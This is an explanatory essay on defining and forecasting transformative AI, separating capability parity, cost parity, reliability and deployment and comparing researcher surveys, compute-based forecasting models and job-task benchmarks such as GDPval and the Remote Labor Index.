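# Capability parity and cost parity as milestones for forecasting transformative AI

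## What does it mean to say that AI can do everything humans do?

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) often give a year for "human-level AI" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), meaning a machine, or a collection of machines, that can do whatever people can do. Governments, companies and safety researchers make plans around these dates. But "AI can do everything humans do" could describe several different events, which might happen in different years or even different decades.

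The term "human-level AI" is ambiguous about cost. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, asked whether an AI qualifies if it does what a person does for ten billion dollars a year, or whether it must also cost about as much as a person. In common usage, the term can mean either AI that reproduces a human at any cost and speed, or AI that could replace a human because it is as cheap and works in the same situations. In *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, Katja Grace (2015), who runs the project, wrote that people often imagine both kinds arriving together, "seemingly for lack of conceptual distinction". She argued that the first kind could plausibly exist years before the second and should arguably be much less exciting economically.

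### Four milestones and one set of accounts

Grace's distinction yields two milestones. *Capability parity* means that AI can do a task, or all tasks, at least as well as people, whatever it costs to run. *Cost parity* means that AI does the work at least as well as people for the same money or less. Two more terms are needed to describe whether people can safely leave the work to AI and whether they have done so. The *reliability threshold* is the success rate an AI must reach before people can leave a given task to it. A *deployment milestone* is the point at which AI does a stated share of real work.

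In this example, which uses invented figures, a bookkeeper closes a small firm's accounts every month. She matches invoices to bank payments, chases missing receipts, sorts the expenses and gives the owner a statement. The work takes her ten hours at $40 an hour, so it costs $400. She gets it right in 99 months out of 100, and a month with mistakes costs the firm $10,000 in penalties and corrections. Then an AI system for the same job comes on the market and improves over nine years.

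| Year (invented) | Cost of running the AI for one month's accounts | Months it gets right, out of 100 | Firms using it, out of 100 | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4,000 | 90 | 0 | Capability parity |
| 3 | $400 | 93 | 1 | Cost parity |
| 4 | $100 | 97 | 5 | Reliability threshold |
| 9 | $20 | 99 | 50 | Deployment in half of firms |

In year 1, when a run goes well, the system produces accounts as good as the bookkeeper's. This is capability parity, but it is no use to the owner, because the system's work would cost ten times as much as the bookkeeper's. The *cost ratio*, which is the cost of the AI's work divided by the cost of a person's work on the same task, is therefore 10. It falls to 1 in year 3.

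The owner would still lose money by switching. If the system works without anyone checking its work and fails in 7 months out of 100, it costs the firm an average of $1,100 a month, which is $400 to run it plus 7% of the $10,000 that a failure costs. The bookkeeper costs $500, which is $400 plus 1% of $10,000. By year 4 the system costs only $100 a month to run, so it is cheaper than the bookkeeper if its failures cost less than $400 a month on average, or if it fails in fewer than 4% of months. The reliability threshold at that price is therefore 96%, and the system meets it. Even so, only 5% of firms use it, because owners trust the person they know and existing contracts haven't expired. Adoption doesn't reach half of all firms until year 9.

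On a strict reading, a system that botches the books one month in ten has not matched the bookkeeper, so capability parity includes much of reliability. It still helps to separate the two, because people tend to announce parity based on tests, and a good test result is weak evidence of dependable work. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, lists a "capability-reliability gap" among the reasons evaluating a model does not show whether a product is useful. Narayanan notes that AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions.

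The milestones need not occur in the order the table lists them. Cost parity on a task cannot come before capability parity, since its definition includes doing the task "at least as well", but deployment can come before both. AI Impacts imagines AI that replaces every hairdresser by giving slightly worse haircuts very cheaply, without ever having matched human hairdressers' skill. The timing of a milestone also depends on how many tasks it covers. If some diners will always prefer a human waiter, AI may never compete for every waiting job, and for that reason AI Impacts considers a standard that demands all economically useful skills too high. A milestone for "everything" cannot be reached until AI meets the standard on the last task, so it may come later than a milestone for "most work".

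Song (2026) puts much of this into equations in *AGI and the Limits of Value Production*. In the model, A is the level of AI capability. The share of tasks that AI could technically take over is 1 − e^(−βA), which climbs towards 100%, and the cost of replacing one unit of labour is m₀e^(−γA), which falls from a starting value m₀. The cost reaches the wage w when A = ln(m₀/w)/γ, and AI can do a share s of all tasks when A = −ln(1 − s)/β. Since β and γ are separate constants, either milestone can come first. If AI initially costs ten times the wage and both constants equal 1, the cost falls to the wage at A = 2.3, before AI can do 95% of tasks at A = 3.0. If γ is halved, the cost does not reach the wage until A = 4.6, after AI can do 95% of tasks. The model treats actual adoption as a separate variable that only gradually approaches the share of tasks AI could technically take over. Song also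 derives falling profits from the assumption that only human labour creates new value. Many economists would reject that assumption, but the separation of the milestones does not depend on it. The model is also cruder than the bookkeeper's case, since it applies one cost to every task and has no term for reliability.

### Human-level at everything, superhuman at most things

AI's skills improve at different speeds, so a system can do everything people do only once its slowest skill reaches the human level. By then, its other skills will have had years to pass that level. Computers could add up the bookkeeper's columns faster and more accurately than she could for decades before any machine could write a tactful letter to a customer about a missing receipt. Grace also used arithmetic as her example, saying that a "human-level" AI built in 2015 would have been far better than people at it.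 The term therefore describes an AI that is at least as good as a person in every respect and far better in many.

AI Impacts considered a looser standard, "competitive with a human", under which a machine could make up for missing skills with superhuman ones. But companies already pay more for some machines than for a worker, so even a microscope might meet this standard, and nobody expects microscopes to put people out of work or shape the future. AI Impacts therefore kept the strict standard, but warned that predictions about human-level AI may start to come true before any system technically qualifies. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree with this warning, although they doubt that AGI will bring sudden change of any kind. In their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, they expect people to feel AI's transformative effects long before it is fully humanlike, because it is superhuman in many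 ways but understands the world less well than a toddler in others.

### Training once, running every time

The price in "cost parity" needs to be defined carefully because an AI model costs money both to train and to run. In training, a developer feeds the model huge quantities of data and adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well. OpenAI used more than 100,000 specialised chips at a site in Texas to train GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. The developer pays for training once per version, but each request to the finished model requires more computation. The cost of that computation is the *inference cost*.

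If training costs F, running the model on one task costs c, and customers bring N tasks, the average cost per task is F/N + c. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that training cost $1 billion and closing one month's accounts costs $100 to run. Training adds $1,000 to each set of accounts if the model closes a million of them, but only $10 if it closes a hundred million, while the running cost stays at $100. Because the training share shrinks with use, comparisons with human wages mostly depend on inference cost, though a company that never recovers its training bill will struggle to pay for the next model. The cost of training people doesn't spread out in the same way, because every new bookkeeper has to learn the trade from the beginning, whereas running a second copy of a trained model requires only more chips.

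Inference cost also helps to explain why an any-cost version can come first. Developers can often get better work out of the same model by letting it run for longer or make many attempts, both of which use more computation. A lab that wants to show that AI can close the accounts may be willing to spend $4,000 on the demonstration. AI Impacts pointed out that an early system might be much slower than a person as well as more expensive, and thought it hard to say how much time would pass between the any-cost machine and the human-cost one.

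### Transformative AI and AGI

Some forecasters ask how much AI changes the world, rather than how it compares with a person. *Transformative AI* is AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), the term's original text, begins with roughly this definition. Holden Karnofsky wrote it for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. The definition requires an actual transition, so a highly capable system that nobody uses would not qualify. This makes it closest to a deployment milestone, although it doesn't specify what share of work AI must do.

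Because the rough version leaves so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a detailed one with three alternatives, any of which is enough:

- AI could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that people eventually credit with driving such a transition. This is capability parity in one profession, at no stated price, plus a verdict that only history can deliver.
- AI could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in the world in 2016, or more than half of world wages, unaided and at costs in the same range as employing people. This is close to cost parity for half the economy.
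- AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself become the main driver of a transition. None of the four milestones captures this, since it involves no comparison with workers.

The date in the jobs clause, "half of the jobs of 2016", keeps the threshold fixed. People move to other tasks as machines take over their old ones, so a threshold of "half of current jobs" would move further away as AI approached it. Karnofsky also said that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thought that anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one.

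Economists have since used the word "transformative" for work that AI has actually taken over. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) reserve "transformative effects" for the most extreme of their three scenarios, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows by 15% a year.

The best-known definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is slightly more than capability parity, because the systems must outperform humans rather than match them, but it covers only most work, not all of it. "Highly autonomous" suggests that the systems must be reliable, but the charter gives no rate. The definition also doesn't specify a price or the share of work that the systems must actually be doing. A reader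 could still count price as part of performance, on the ground that a worker who charges ten times as much for the same accounts does not outperform other workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor read the same sentence in the charter as being about deployment. They argue that whether AI outperforms people at their jobs is a fact about the state of the world, not a property of an AI system, so testing for it in a laboratory is a category error. In their example, AI cannot do a medical researcher's job, however capable it is, unless society lets it run large experiments on people. This goes further than the charter's wording requires, since one can still ask what a system would achieve with the permissions a human researcher has. But it is hard to see how anyone would find out without granting the system some of those permissions.

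Some other definitions of AGI describe what happens after deployment. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, includes one that requires $100 billion in profits and another that requires the world economy to grow by 10% a year in the brief survey in *AGI*. By contrast, Restrepo (2025), in *We Wont be Missed*, assumes that AGI makes it feasible to do all economically valuable work with computers, and shows that the economy might still leave some inessential work to people.

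With so much left open, people can disagree about whether the same system counts as AGI. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disputed the commentator Dean Ball's claim that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's definition. She wrote that, among other things, it could not yet run a vending machine at a profit. When Astra appeared that September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived years earlier, with the first large language models, because they were general even though they were barely articulate. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming "AGI"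 is imminent* that a pocket calculator is the reverse, superhuman but narrow. These people disagree partly about what the machines can do, but a good deal of their disagreement is about which test to apply.

### Why a forecaster has to choose

Forecast dates are comparable only if they refer to the same milestone. In the bookkeeper's case, forecasters who agree about every number in the table may still answer "year 1" or "year 9", depending on which milestone they mean. Two who both say "year 4" may disagree completely, if one means that AI will be good enough to use unsupervised and the other means that half of all firms will be using it. Cotra estimates that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

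The choice also determines what evidence counts. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, a test of realistic job tasks, while the economic effects of AI stayed muted. That result supports a prediction of capability parity on those tasks, but not a prediction that AI would be doing the jobs.

Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* says a milestone should be easy to judge and bear directly on the real world, but these demands conflict. Capability tests give early results, but usually on a proxy for the work. Worker displacement is a direct measure of real-world impact, but in many jobs it shows up late because regulation and ordinary friction hold back systems that can already do the work. Cotra advises choosing a milestone by its purpose. She is concerned with whether AI could take over the world, so she forecasts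 when AI could keep itself running without any people, which depends on what people have let it operate as well as on what it can do. The large surveys of AI researchers instead use a milestone that requires machines to be both better and cheaper than workers, regardless of whether they are adopted.

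## What have forecasters been asked to predict, and how much does the wording change the date?

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It writes to everyone it can find who recently published at certain leading AI conferences and asks when various things will become possible. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people and got 2,778 responses, a rate it puts at 15%. According to its *FAQ* on methods, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid participants so that the answers wouldn't come mainly from people with strong views.

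Each respondent gives three points on a curve, such as the years by which they think a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having been reached. The team fits a smooth curve to each person's points and averages the curves. The headline date is the year the average curve reaches 50%.

### Every task and every occupation

The surveys' main milestone is *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), a term an earlier poll had used for an easier milestone. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) defined HLMI as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. This definition requires capability parity for most jobs but doesn't mention price. The median respondent gave even odds of HLMI by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

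Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which reports the 2016 survey, kept the term HLMI but defined it more strictly, as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury, and the question ended with "Think feasibility, not adoption." This is a slightly strict form of cost parity for all tasks, because machines have to beat people on both quality and price. Grace and her co-authors expected looser definitions to produce earlier dates. Müller and Bostrom's dates were indeed earlier than the 2016 survey's 2061, but the two polls also reached different people.

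A smaller group of respondents got a question about *full automation of labour* (FAOL) instead. An occupation counts as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL arrives when this is true of all occupations. The question has the same exemption for jury members and the same instruction about feasibility as the HLMI question, but the dates below differ greatly between the two. They include the dates that *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported for 2022 and 2023.

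| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The headline of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the 2024 survey respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

The gap looks like a logical error. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every job, and the chance of FAOL by any given year should be at least as high as the chance of HLMI. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual researcher necessarily contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have agreed on average, and in three surveys they have differed by more than sixty years. The gap is much smaller for the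 year when the forecast chance reaches 10%, which in the 2023 survey was 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL.

### Testing the explanations

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they list several possible explanations, some of which can be tested with the surveys' data.

The survey answers give little support to the idea that physical work explains the later dates for FAOL. Researchers may picture a plumber when they read "occupation" and screen work when they read "task", and so expect FAOL to have to wait for robots. But when asked in 2023 to name an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable, respondents most often chose computing and mathematical jobs (91 answers), then science jobs (77). Health care came third, and no manual trade made the top five. The 2016 answers fit the explanation even less well. Depending on the region where they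 had studied, respondents expected the automation of shop assistants to take 10 to 20 years, of surgeons 31 to 46 years, and of AI researchers 80 to 124 years. They may think their own job unusually hard, but they can't have put it last because of manual labour, since AI research is desk work. Every part of it also falls under "every task", which the HLMI group expected machines to master in 45 years.

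Different assumptions could also explain some of the gap, but they could explain all of it only if respondents thought a major disruption was likely. Only the HLMI group had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so the FAOL forecast may be later because respondents were allowing for wars and other catastrophes. The FAOL forecast is 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116, and a straight line between those points gives about 15% by 2047, when the HLMI forecast is 50%. For disruption alone to reduce 50% to 15%, respondents would have to put the chance of a disruption big enough to prevent full automation at about 70%. If the true FAOL figure for 2047 is 20%, they would have to put it at 60%.

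The order of the questions probably matters more. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just done this will probably date "all occupations" by the hardest one, which is the correct way to answer. Someone asked about HLMI without this preparation may think of typical tasks and forget the difficult ones. Asking about the hardest task before the HLMI question would test this. Question order can't explain the whole gap, though, because the 2016 respondents gave a later date for a single job, their own, than the HLMI group gave for all tasks.

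Grace and colleagues also suspect, from testing the questions on people, that some respondents read FAOL as requiring firms to have adopted the machines, although the question rules this out. In that case, some of the 69 years is adoption lag, the time between a technology becoming usable and its wide use. This misreading seems plausible, because it is odd to think about an occupation without thinking about employers, regulators and customers. But nobody knows how many of the 69 years it accounts for.

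The date 2116 is also less reliable than it looks. Half of the respondents give probabilities for fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so in 2023 the last year they considered was 2073. For them, anything later comes from the shape of the fitted curve. Averaging the curves can also make the date unstable. Suppose one person is sure that full automation will arrive by 2040 and another sees no chance of it before 2100. The average of their curves stays at 50% between those years, so a tiny change in either person's answer could move the headline date from 2040 to 2100. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both fitting and combining the curves depend on judgement calls. It is safer to read the FAOL result as "probably not within fifty years" than as a prediction about 2116.

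### Other ways in which wording moves the date

The format of the question has a large effect even when the milestone stays the same. Half of the 2023 respondents gave the probability of HLMI by certain years, and the other half gave the years by which HLMI would reach certain probabilities. Both formats describe the same curve, but the first group's answers implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 34 years, while the second group's implied a 50% chance within 17. AI Impacts doesn't know which format is more accurate, so it weights them equally.

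The HLMI date moved by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Changes in wording moved it further, by 17 years for asking about probabilities instead of years and by 69 for asking about occupations instead of tasks. Grace and colleagues accept that if such changes in framing have large effects, even the aggregate answers are not an accurate guide.

Who responds to a survey also affects the date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. AI Impacts found a bias in the opposite direction in its 2023 survey. People who had studied in Asia were less likely than others to respond, and those who did expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, so a representative sample would have given a somewhat earlier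 date.

Readers of a survey can also misunderstand what it measured. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys scientists, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters. LEAP describes several scenarios for AI in 2030 and asks panelists what share of the panel will eventually say that each one fits best. The average expert's answer for the "rapid" scenario was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, then corrected it after the blogger titotal objected. *Introducing LEAP* records the correction in an update. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and 77% will choose something slower thinks there is no chance that a majority will choose "rapid".

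None of these comparisons isolates the effect of price. HLMI and FAOL both include "more cheaply", so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of those words. The 2023 survey also asked about 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a hit song, without mentioning price. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could make AI do it within a year. But these tasks cover much less work than HLMI does, so the questions can't stand in for a version of HLMI that ignores cost. Forecasting models are more useful here because their builders have to decide where to account for cost.

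### Where cost enters the forecasting models

The early models were mostly about the price of hardware. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching the human brain would take about ten trillion operations per second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Both machines would be equally powerful, so the twenty years between the dates come entirely from the difference in price.

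Neither price has much to do with wages. A $650,000 machine that runs around the clock for three years costs about $25 an hour, leaving out electricity, so it could compete with a worker paid that much. On Moravec's trend, computing becomes 10,000 times cheaper in twenty years, so a $650,000 machine with the power of a brain would arrive in roughly 2016, about fourteen years before the $1,000 one. Ray Kurzweil used the same strict $1,000 standard in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and expected that sum to buy a brain's worth of computing by around 2020. He did not expect machines to pass for human in conversation until 2029, because they would also need the right software.

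Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", which she wrote for Open Philanthropy, was mainly about the cost of training. It has three steps:

1. Estimate how many operations it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. Cotra used biology as a guide. At the low end was the computation that a brain does while a child grows up, about 10^24 operations, and at the high end was all the computation that nervous systems did during evolution, about 10^41.
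2. Estimate how much training a developer could afford in each year. This is the largest budget anyone would spend, multiplied by the operations that a dollar buys, multiplied by the improvement in algorithms since 2020.
3. Calculate the probability that the amount in step 1 is smaller than the amount in step 2. That is the probability that someone can afford to train transformative AI by that year.

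Cotra assumed that the largest training budget would be $1 billion in 2025 and would double every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. She also assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. Together, these trends double the amount of training the largest budget can buy about 1.3 times a year, which is a tenfold increase roughly every two and a half years while budgets are still rising. So an estimate in step 1 that is ten times too high delays the forecast by only about two and a half years. The range of dates was still wide because the anchors differ by a factor of 10^17. Cotra's median was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

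"Affordable" here means that a developer can pay for the training run, not that customers will find the finished model cheaper than a person. One reason to treat the second question as minor is that anyone who can train such a system can also run many copies of it. Suppose a training run uses 10^30 operations and takes 10 million seconds, or about four months. The chips must then do 10^23 operations a second. Cotra's central guess was that a transformative model would need about 10^16 operations a second to run, so once training ends, the same chips could run ten million copies.

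Each copy may still be expensive to run. An H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, does at most roughly 10^15 operations a second. A model that needs 10^16 operations a second would occupy ten of them, which would cost $25 an hour if each rents for $2.50. A model that needs 10^18 would cost $2,500 an hour, and capability parity would arrive long before cost parity. Nobody knows the required number of operations to within a factor of a hundred, so the gap between the two dates is also uncertain.

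Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), also written for Open Philanthropy, brings running costs back in. Its milestones refer to the share of cognitive tasks that AI can "readily" perform, meaning tasks that organisations could hand over at a profit after no more than a year of engineering and reorganisation. An AI that closes a firm's accounts for $4,000 can't readily perform that task if a bookkeeper charges $400. In the model, each task requires computation for both training and running the AI, and within limits a developer can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. In Davidson's central estimate, AI takes about three years to go from readily performing 20% of cognitive tasks to readily performing all of them. Because the profit requirement applies at both ends, that period can be short even if AI could do all the tasks at a very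 high price well before the period began.

### Cost as a step with its own probability

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, separated cost from capability more sharply than anyone above. In this entry to an Open Philanthropy essay contest, they took AGI to mean AI that can perform nearly all valuable tasks "at human cost or less", and stressed that this is a much higher bar than "expensive superhuman AGI". They split the arrival of AGI by 2043 into ten steps, estimated each step's probability assuming the earlier ones succeed, and multiplied the probabilities. The last column leaves out the step about running costs.

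| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Product so far | Product without the cost step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% | (left out) |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% | 14% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% | 6.6% |
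| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% | 4.6% |
| Delays that AI itself causes do not derail it | 90% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% | 0.4% | 2.5% |

The step on running costs lowers the product more than any other. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 24% chance of something close to capability parity for software, which falls to less than 4% once they include this step. Leaving it out raises their final answer from 0.4% to 2.5%, so a reader who rejected their view of running costs but accepted everything else would still think transformative AGI by 2043 very unlikely.

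A known weakness of the method is that people find it hard to take "if the earlier steps succeed" seriously enough. If someone had invented algorithms for AGI that learn faster than people, investors would put far more money into chips, power stations and cheaper ways of running the algorithms. The probabilities for later steps should assume that world, not the world of 2023. If they are too low, multiplying ten of them makes the error much worse.

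Developments since 2023 mostly suggest that 16% was too low. Cotra wrote around the start of 2026 that AI often either can't do a task on any realistic budget or can do it very cheaply compared with a human. If that also holds for a system that can do nearly everything, cost is hardly a separate obstacle. Raising the probability of this step from 16% to 80% would bring the product of all the steps to 2%. Investor subsidies don't fully explain the low prices, either. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin judged in July that Anthropic was probably charging more than twice what it costs to answer a prompt. He also estimated that the supply of AI computation was tripling every year, which bears on the step about chips and power.

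Hardware prices have been less helpful. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that the cost of a given amount of computation fell by about 30% a year over the past decade, a rate that would make it roughly 400 times cheaper by 2043. But the rent for an H100 rose by 50% between December 2025 and July 2026, because demand for AI agents grew faster than the supply of chips. Today's tasks are also an uncertain guide to the step, which concerns the running cost of an AI that can do nearly all valuable work. The tasks that AI does now may be the ones that need little computation, and present cost ratios vary a great deal from task to task.

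### How forecasts of different milestones have fared

Nobody can score a forecast of HLMI yet, but some shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. In December 2024 Cotra registered predictions for the end of 2025. She overestimated AI's scores on every benchmark except FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. She greatly underestimated revenue. She expected the combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach about $17 billion, and it reached $30.5 billion. Part of the error may come from the starting figure of $4.5 billion, which a friend of hers thought should have been about $6.4 billion. Applying her growth rate to the higher figure gives $24 billion, which is still about a fifth too low.

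Cotra remarked that this reverses the usual belief that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate how useful AI will be. The usual belief did better over the following months, at least on benchmarks. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. As a member of the LEAP panel in August 2025, he had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had also predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. The two scorecards don't really conflict, because Cotra started from higher expectations and was predicting only one year, while Todd's forecasts allowed for a slowdown from the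 fast progress of 2024 that didn't happen.

The largest errors were professional researchers' forecasts about mathematics. In 2023 AI Impacts' respondents gave AI a 50% chance of proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal within 22 years, and of solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. In the 2024 survey, according to Todd, the median date for solving such a problem was about 2054. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, and in October that it had solved hundreds of other open problems. The LEAP experts were divided in 2025, when a quarter of them gave an 81% chance of such a solution by 2040 and another quarter gave only 30%. All these forecasts were about capability regardless of cost, and nearly all of them were too late.

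Revenue also came in above most forecasts, though by less. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very rapid progress, put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. But Todd thinks his own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' year-end revenue may prove too optimistic, and AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) links to a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's revenue was running $20 billion below earlier projections.

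The accuracy of forecasts about the use of AI at work has depended on who made them. Most LEAP forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Bold claims by famous people did worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026, and only one, a gold medal for AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad, came true on time. Three of the four misses were about work: that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five predictions are a tiny sample, and the site selects the most publicized ones, which are likely to be the most extreme.

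None of these forecasts compared the cost of AI's work with the cost of a person's, so they provide no track record for cost parity. The revenue forecasts come closest, but revenue depends on both price and volume. If AI did the same amount of work at half the price, it would be closer to cost parity or further past it, but the companies selling it would receive half the revenue.

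## Do high benchmark scores show that AI can do whole jobs?

The mathematics and programming benchmarks that surprised forecasters cover very little of what people do for a living. To estimate how close AI is to general capability parity, a researcher can instead measure coverage by taking a sample of the tasks people do, giving each one to an AI and a person, and calculating the share on which the AI's work is at least as good. The result applies only to the kinds of tasks that could have been sampled.

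### Two samples of paid work

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) used national statistics to choose 44 occupations for their test, *GDPval*. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US output and chose the mostly digital occupations in each with the highest total earnings. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually some reference files, and the document, spreadsheet or other product that the professional delivered. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

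For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compare the AI's product with the human one without knowing which is which. In the original test, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. Six months later, GPT-5.5 scored 84.9%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67.3%. Because a tie counts for both sides, two equally good experts would each score slightly more than 50%, so 84.9% is well past parity on these tasks. OpenAI has since stopped publishing the win-or-tie rate with its main releases. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) only rates models relative to one another, and the results for GPT-6 Astra omit GDPval.

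*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 finished projects, most of them past work bought from freelancers. The projects include 3D models, floor plans, animations, sound editing and data analysis. They took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the brief and the input files. Three people then judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work and whether it is at least as good as the freelancer's, and the majority decides. The share of projects that pass is called the automation rate.

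| Date | Best agent so far | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (reported by Anthropic) | 41.3% |

The July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Clark (2026) reported it as 16.1% in *Import AI 464* when it first came out. The November figure comes from Anthropic, the model's developer. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

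Some of the July increase may be due to a better setup. The Center gave the agents a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI that criticised the work until it approved it or the budget ran out. But Opus 4.8 scored only 8.3% with the same setup, so much of the improvement must come from the model itself.

The automation rate also gives every project equal weight, regardless of price. In 2025, Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these made up only 1.2% of what the freelancers had charged for the whole set ($1,720 of $143,991).

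### Why the same model scored 85% and 6%

GPT-5.5 matched or beat the expert in 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval but completed only 6.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Both tests consist of work done on a computer, and in both, people compare the AI's work with a professional's.

The kind of work probably explains most of the difference. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration, which are among the things language models do best. An agent that animates an advertisement has to operate professional software and spot visual mistakes in the result. In the 2025 tests, the judges found poor quality in 46% of the agents' products, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes. In July 2026, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive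 picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen.

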